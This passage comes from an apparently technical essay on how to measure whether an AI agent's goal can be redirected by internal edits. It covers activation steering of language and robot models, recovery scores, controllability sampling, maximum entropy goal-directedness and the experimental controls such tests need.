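A general planner would use much of the same machinery for other subgoals, but the evidence for this is less favourable. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads (components that copy information from earlier tokens) that carry the planned rhyme forward. In four couplets, these heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. They contributed little when the model prepared the answer to a question, which relied mainly on other parts. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found separate mechanisms for articles and couplets. They call their models' planning abilities "piecemeal", because a model learns to plan for a particular task when it has the capacity and the task is common enough to matter in training. These findings fit a collection of routines better than one search that accepts many goals.

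There is even less evidence that editing a language-model agent's internals can change its goal. The language model that moved around a grid changed its move only when experimenters replaced the activations in every layer, and doing that is little different from changing its prompt.

All these results come from models far less capable than those at the top of METR's chart, and the models wrote their couplets without reasoning in text first. Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models, and they expect some kinds of training to encourage it. In ordinary training on text, a model that fails to plan ahead and predicts "a" instead of "an" is still given the correct article before it predicts the next word. In reinforcement learning on its own output, the model has to continue from its mistake, so choosing an ending before it starts helps it more.

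## How to measure the degree of retargetability

In the couplet experiments, one edit succeeded in 70% of cases and another in 63%. We can't tell from these figures which edit worked better, because the studies used different models and definitions of success. A fair comparison needs at least five measurements: how many new goals the system reaches, how well it does compared with an agent trained for them, how much the system must be changed, which other abilities it loses, and whether it still succeeds when its environment changes.

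### The range of goals

Experimenters should list the goals before they try any edit, or they may list only the ones that worked. They should also score each kind of goal separately. Suppose an edited maze agent can reach 90 of 99 squares but can't avoid any of them. A combined score of 90 out of 198 wouldn't show that it fails at every avoidance goal.

Nobody can list every outcome a language model might produce. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate the range by sampling instead. They call the outcomes that some input can produce from a given starting point the reachable set. A system is controllable over a set of outcomes if it can reach all of them from every starting point. To estimate the reachable set, they try random inputs and record what happens. If there are *N* possible outcomes, they need at least

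*m* = max(*N*, ln(*δ*/*N*) / ln(1 − *p*))

samples. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the record then includes every outcome that random inputs produce with probability *p* or more.

Suppose we make random edits to a maze agent and record which of the 100 squares it ends on. To be 95% confident of finding every square that has at least a 1% chance of being the endpoint, we need ln(0.0005)/ln(0.99), or 757 edits. But random sampling would probably miss a square that only one carefully chosen edit can reach. Ending on a square is also easier than ending there on request, an ability that Cheng and colleagues treat as a separate property called calibration. They found that language and image models were seldom controllable even on simple tasks, and that results varied a lot between models and tasks.

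### The recovery score

As an illustration, suppose random behaviour reaches a new goal in 10% of trials, an edited agent in 40%, and an agent retrained for that goal in 85%. The edit gains 0.30 over random behaviour, while retraining gains 0.75. The edit therefore recovers 0.30/0.75, or 40%, of the possible gain. In general,

recovery = (edited − random) / (retrained − random).

The score can exceed 100% if the retrained agent is poor, for example because it rarely found the goal while exploring.

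When the score is an average over several goals, it depends on which goals the experimenters chose. Suppose the agent already favours some easy goals, such as squares on its usual route. It reaches them 80% of the time with or without the edit. On hard goals, the edit raises its success from 10% to 20%. If a third of the goals are easy, the edited agent's average is 40%, as before. The table changes only the share of easy goals:

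| Share of easy goals | Unedited | Edited | Recovery over random (10%) | Recovery over unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| One third | 33% | 40% | 40% | 13% |
| Four fifths | 66% | 68% | 77% | 11% |

The same edit scores from 13% to 77% when random behaviour is the baseline, although it never helps with an easy goal. Using the unedited agent as the baseline removes most of this distortion, but an edit that merely makes the agent move at random can then score above zero. If the unedited agent never reaches the new goal, such an edit raises its success from 0% to 10% and scores 0.10/0.85, or 12%. Reports should therefore give all four success rates.

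*Behavior Uncloning* (2026) gives a real example of why the unedited rate matters. Its method edits the weights of a robot policy so that the robot uses only some of the four routes it has learned for a task. With two acceptable routes, success rose from 41.0% to 70.3%. With three, it rose from 61.5% to 72.0%. The final rates are almost the same, but the edit contributed 29.3 percentage points in one case and 10.5 in the other. (These are plan edits, since the task stays the same.)

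Tests of language models can over-represent easy goals too. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* that people often ask for a text to be more formal and longer, but rarely more formal and shorter. A test based on real chats therefore mostly measures how well a model handles the common request. Their own test samples goals evenly across a text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length.

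### The size of the change

Retraining the whole agent gives a recovery score of 100% by definition, so the score means little unless we also know how large the change was. Changes have no common unit of size, since prompts are measured in tokens, internal edits in the number of activations or weights altered, and further training in steps. Counting parameters, as in the smallest-set definition of a goal, leaves out the compute needed to find them. Bush's grafts changed as few as 500 weights, but he needed 50 million training steps to find which ones to change and what values to give them.

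In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) compared edits that require different amounts of effort. They edited *π*<sub>0.5</sub>, a network that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. The simulated tasks included moving the correct one of two bowls onto a plate. Each edit changed the network's activations for one term, such as "stove", to resemble those for another, such as "wooden cabinet", while the written instruction stayed the same.

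Copying the activations from the other instruction made the arm complete the other task in 10 out of 10 trials in both bowl scenes. But this method has to run the network on the other instruction at every decision. It takes less computation to add a fixed vector, the average difference between the two words' activations over 256 recorded images. With this vector, the arm succeeded in 5 to 9 trials out of 10 at the vector's natural size and in 8 to 10 at twice that size. A single success rate would not show how success varies with edit size, so experimenters should report success at several sizes.

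### Damage to other abilities

A retargeted agent should stop pursuing its old goal but keep its skills. One way to check this is to look at what the agent does when retargeting fails. In 89% of the trials where Perales Valdes and Garg's main feature edits failed to produce the new task, the arm completed the old one. This suggests that most of these edits failed because they didn't redirect the arm, not because they damaged its skills.

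Chang, Schnabel and colleagues measure unwanted changes more directly. They represent each text as a point whose coordinates are its properties, each scaled from 0 to 1. The steering error is the distance from the model's output, *ẑ*, to the requested point, *z*\*. They split this error into miscalibration, which is moving too far or not far enough in the requested direction (from the original text, *z*₀, towards *z*\*), and side effects, which are movements in other directions.

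For example, suppose a text scores 0.5 on both difficulty and formality, and a user asks for a difficulty of 0.9 with no change in formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.8 on both. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. The miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because the model fell short by a quarter of the requested change in difficulty. The side-effect score is the unrequested movement divided by the total movement, which is 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.71.

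The largest Llama model tested had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random outputs. Its median side-effect score was 0.718, about what a model would score if, as in the example, it moved each text as far in an unrequested direction as in the requested one. A test that checked only whether the text became harder to read would miss these side effects.

### Success in a changed environment

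Experimenters should repeat their tests with new walls or obstacles, because an edit may have given the agent a new route rather than a new goal. But if the new environment is also harder, a lower score is difficult to interpret.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* avoids this problem by using changes that preserve difficulty. The experimenters reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped its start and goal, and found no significant difference in the model's performance. The swap is especially useful for testing retargeting because it changes the goal without changing the distance to it.

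Some grids also contained a useless key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs on these grids, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. So an agent can reach nearly every goal it is given and still be drawn to something else.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Most existing measures concern how strongly a system pursues a goal, not how easily someone can change that goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that attributing a goal to a system is justified if it helps us predict the system's behaviour.

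To calculate MEG, we compare two predictions of what the system will do. One assumes that it chooses at random. The other assumes that it pursues a particular goal with some level of competence, *β*, but is otherwise as random as possible. If the system chooses among *n* actions at each step,

MEG = max<sub>*β*</sub> E<sub>*π*</sub>[Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (ln *π*<sub>*β*</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) − ln(1/*n*))].

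Here E<sub>*π*</sub> is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and *π*<sub>*β*</sub> is the policy of the imagined goal-seeker. This policy is random when *β* is 0 and chooses the best action more often as *β* rises. MEG uses whichever *β* best predicts the system's behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of its choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the goal.

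A system can have a high MEG and no retargetability. In the ten-by-ten maze, the table of 99 arrows always makes the one best move towards the top-right corner, so its MEG for that goal is the maximum possible, ln 4 (about 1.39) per step. But the table has no input or setting that would send a walker anywhere else.

We can bring MEG closer to a test of retargetability by making the instruction part of the goal. MacDermott and colleagues note that this is necessary to measure an agent that takes its goal as input. Suppose we tell the mouse to approach the cheese in half the trials and to avoid it in the other half. A mouse that always approaches scores 0.69 for the goal "get the cheese" but 0 for "do as instructed", because it obeys only half the time. An obedient mouse gets the reverse scores. A mouse with a stored response to each instruction would score just as high as the obedient mouse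 on "do as instructed", so a high score still isn't evidence of search.

MEG is also hard to compare between goals. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by enlarging the target area from one square to two, three and then four. The optimal policies scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The scores were lower for the larger targets because success at an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to achieve it. A perfectly retargeted agent might therefore appear less goal-directed just because its new goal was easier. MEG also depends on which situations the agent encounters, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores if one early choice leads them to different places.

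### Using the skills it has

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random).

This measure has the same form as the recovery score, but its upper limit is the performance that the model's own abilities should allow, rather than the performance of an agent trained for the new goal.

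In one test, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. The experimenters first test how accurately the model measures when that is its only task, then simulate choosing blocks with that accuracy. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17.2 cm, and the model's towers average 16.1 cm. The model has then achieved 1.1 cm of the 2.2 cm improvement over random that its measuring ability allows, so its goal-directedness is 0.5.

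Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025 and found that most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so the measure seems to capture something more general than skill at one task. But the scores cover only goals given in the prompt, and a model may have other goals from its training, such as keeping its answers short.

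Measuring goal-directedness can help explain a low recovery score. In the earlier illustration, the edited agent succeeded 40% of the time and the retrained one 85%. Suppose separate tests of the edited agent's skills imply that it could succeed 50% of the time. Its goal-directedness is then 0.30/0.40, or 75%, although its recovery score is only 40%. Most of the gap between the two agents is due to missing skill, as Shah's argument about heuristics would predict, and a better goal edit wouldn't close that part.

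### Coherence and resistance to redirection

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to recognize goal-directed policies without knowing the goal. They generated 10,000 small random environments. In half of them, they computed the best policy for a randomly chosen reward, and in the other half they chose a policy at random. They then trained a classifier to tell the two types of policy apart. If the classifier gives a policy a probability *P* of having come from a reward, its goal-directedness is

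*G* = *P* / (1 − *P*).

A policy with a *P* of 0.9 scores 9. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same place, which optimal policies rarely do.

Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama 2, scoring some on one or ten random tokens of each text and others on every token. A classifier could distinguish these versions by their activations, even on a different set of mathematics problems. Training may leave a recognizable trace, but there is no independent way to check that the trace is goal-directedness. The method also never changes a policy's goal, so a table of arrows to one exit could score highly because it is an optimal policy.

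A more recent test, the Functional Intentionality Test, partly measures the opposite of retargetability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the test, which Chiappetta and Mahari based on legal and philosophical accounts of intent. Part of it measures whether a system keeps a stable goal when someone tries to redirect it. A high score is desirable if that person is an attacker, but a system that resisted every new instruction could also score well. We also can't infer from a system's resistance to prompts whether an internal edit would work.

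### Controls

Perales Valdes and Garg's experiments show why a success rate needs controls. On one set of tasks, the robot policy succeeded in 61 of 100 trials with no instruction. An edit tested there could have appeared to work even if the network ignored the instruction, so they used only scenes in which the policy rarely succeeded without an instruction. To measure how well the policy could do the new task without an edit, they also gave it that task's instruction, and it succeeded in at least 19 of 20 trials.

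Every report should also include results for random edits of the same size as the real edit. When Perales Valdes and Garg added random vectors as large as their difference vector, the arm never completed the other task. In another experiment, they replaced a word's features with randomly chosen ones, and the arm completed the other task in up to 17 of 20 trials. Most of the high rates came from one method whose random edits were typically 16 to 54 times as large as the real difference between the words. A large enough random edit can therefore look like retargeting, so reports should give the size of any random edit they use.

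Experiments also need to test a goal that was absent from training. Perales Valdes and Garg redirected the arm between tasks from the benchmark for which the policy had been fine-tuned, so their results show that an edit can select a familiar task, but not whether it can set a new one. Experimenters should check that the new goal did not appear in training under another name, as missed goals do in hindsight relabelling, and should report results for familiar and unfamiliar goals separately.

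Finally, experimenters should run the same tests on a system known not to search. In the ten-by-ten maze, this could be the set of 9,900 arrows, which would give the shortest route to every exit after a change to one input. Robotics has similar systems. *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025) describes a simulated arm whose target moved each time the arm reached it. The arm turned towards the new target and usually reached it within a few control cycles, with no change to the controller's weights. The paper calls this a reactive feedback strategy. If such a system scores as well as the network under study, the test hasn't provided evidence of search.

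### Why one number is not enough

An average success rate doesn't show which goals an agent can reach or how reliably it reaches each one. Suppose one edit lets an agent reach 10 of 100 goals 90% of the time and the others never, while another lets it reach all 100 goals 9% of the time. Both have an average success rate of 9%. Someone who needs a robot to visit ten known places would choose the first edit if it covers those places. Someone worried about an attacker redirecting the robot would need to know the most harmful goal it can reach with each edit.

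Adding the other measurements to the score would make it harder to interpret. We would have to decide how many altered weights are as bad as one lost ability, or how much success in new mazes makes up for failure at avoiding squares. That depends on what the system is for. For example, a user who edits a model once may accept a long search for the right weights, but a user who changes its goal every minute can't.

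Even the success rate for a single goal depends partly on how the experimenter specifies that goal. Liu and colleagues showed that the same world model and search can reach goals they otherwise miss when given nearer targets taken from recorded experience. Success on such tests therefore depends on the choice of target as well as the quality of the model's predictions. Researchers reporting on retargetability have to state how they gave the system the goal and how much of the route they supplied.
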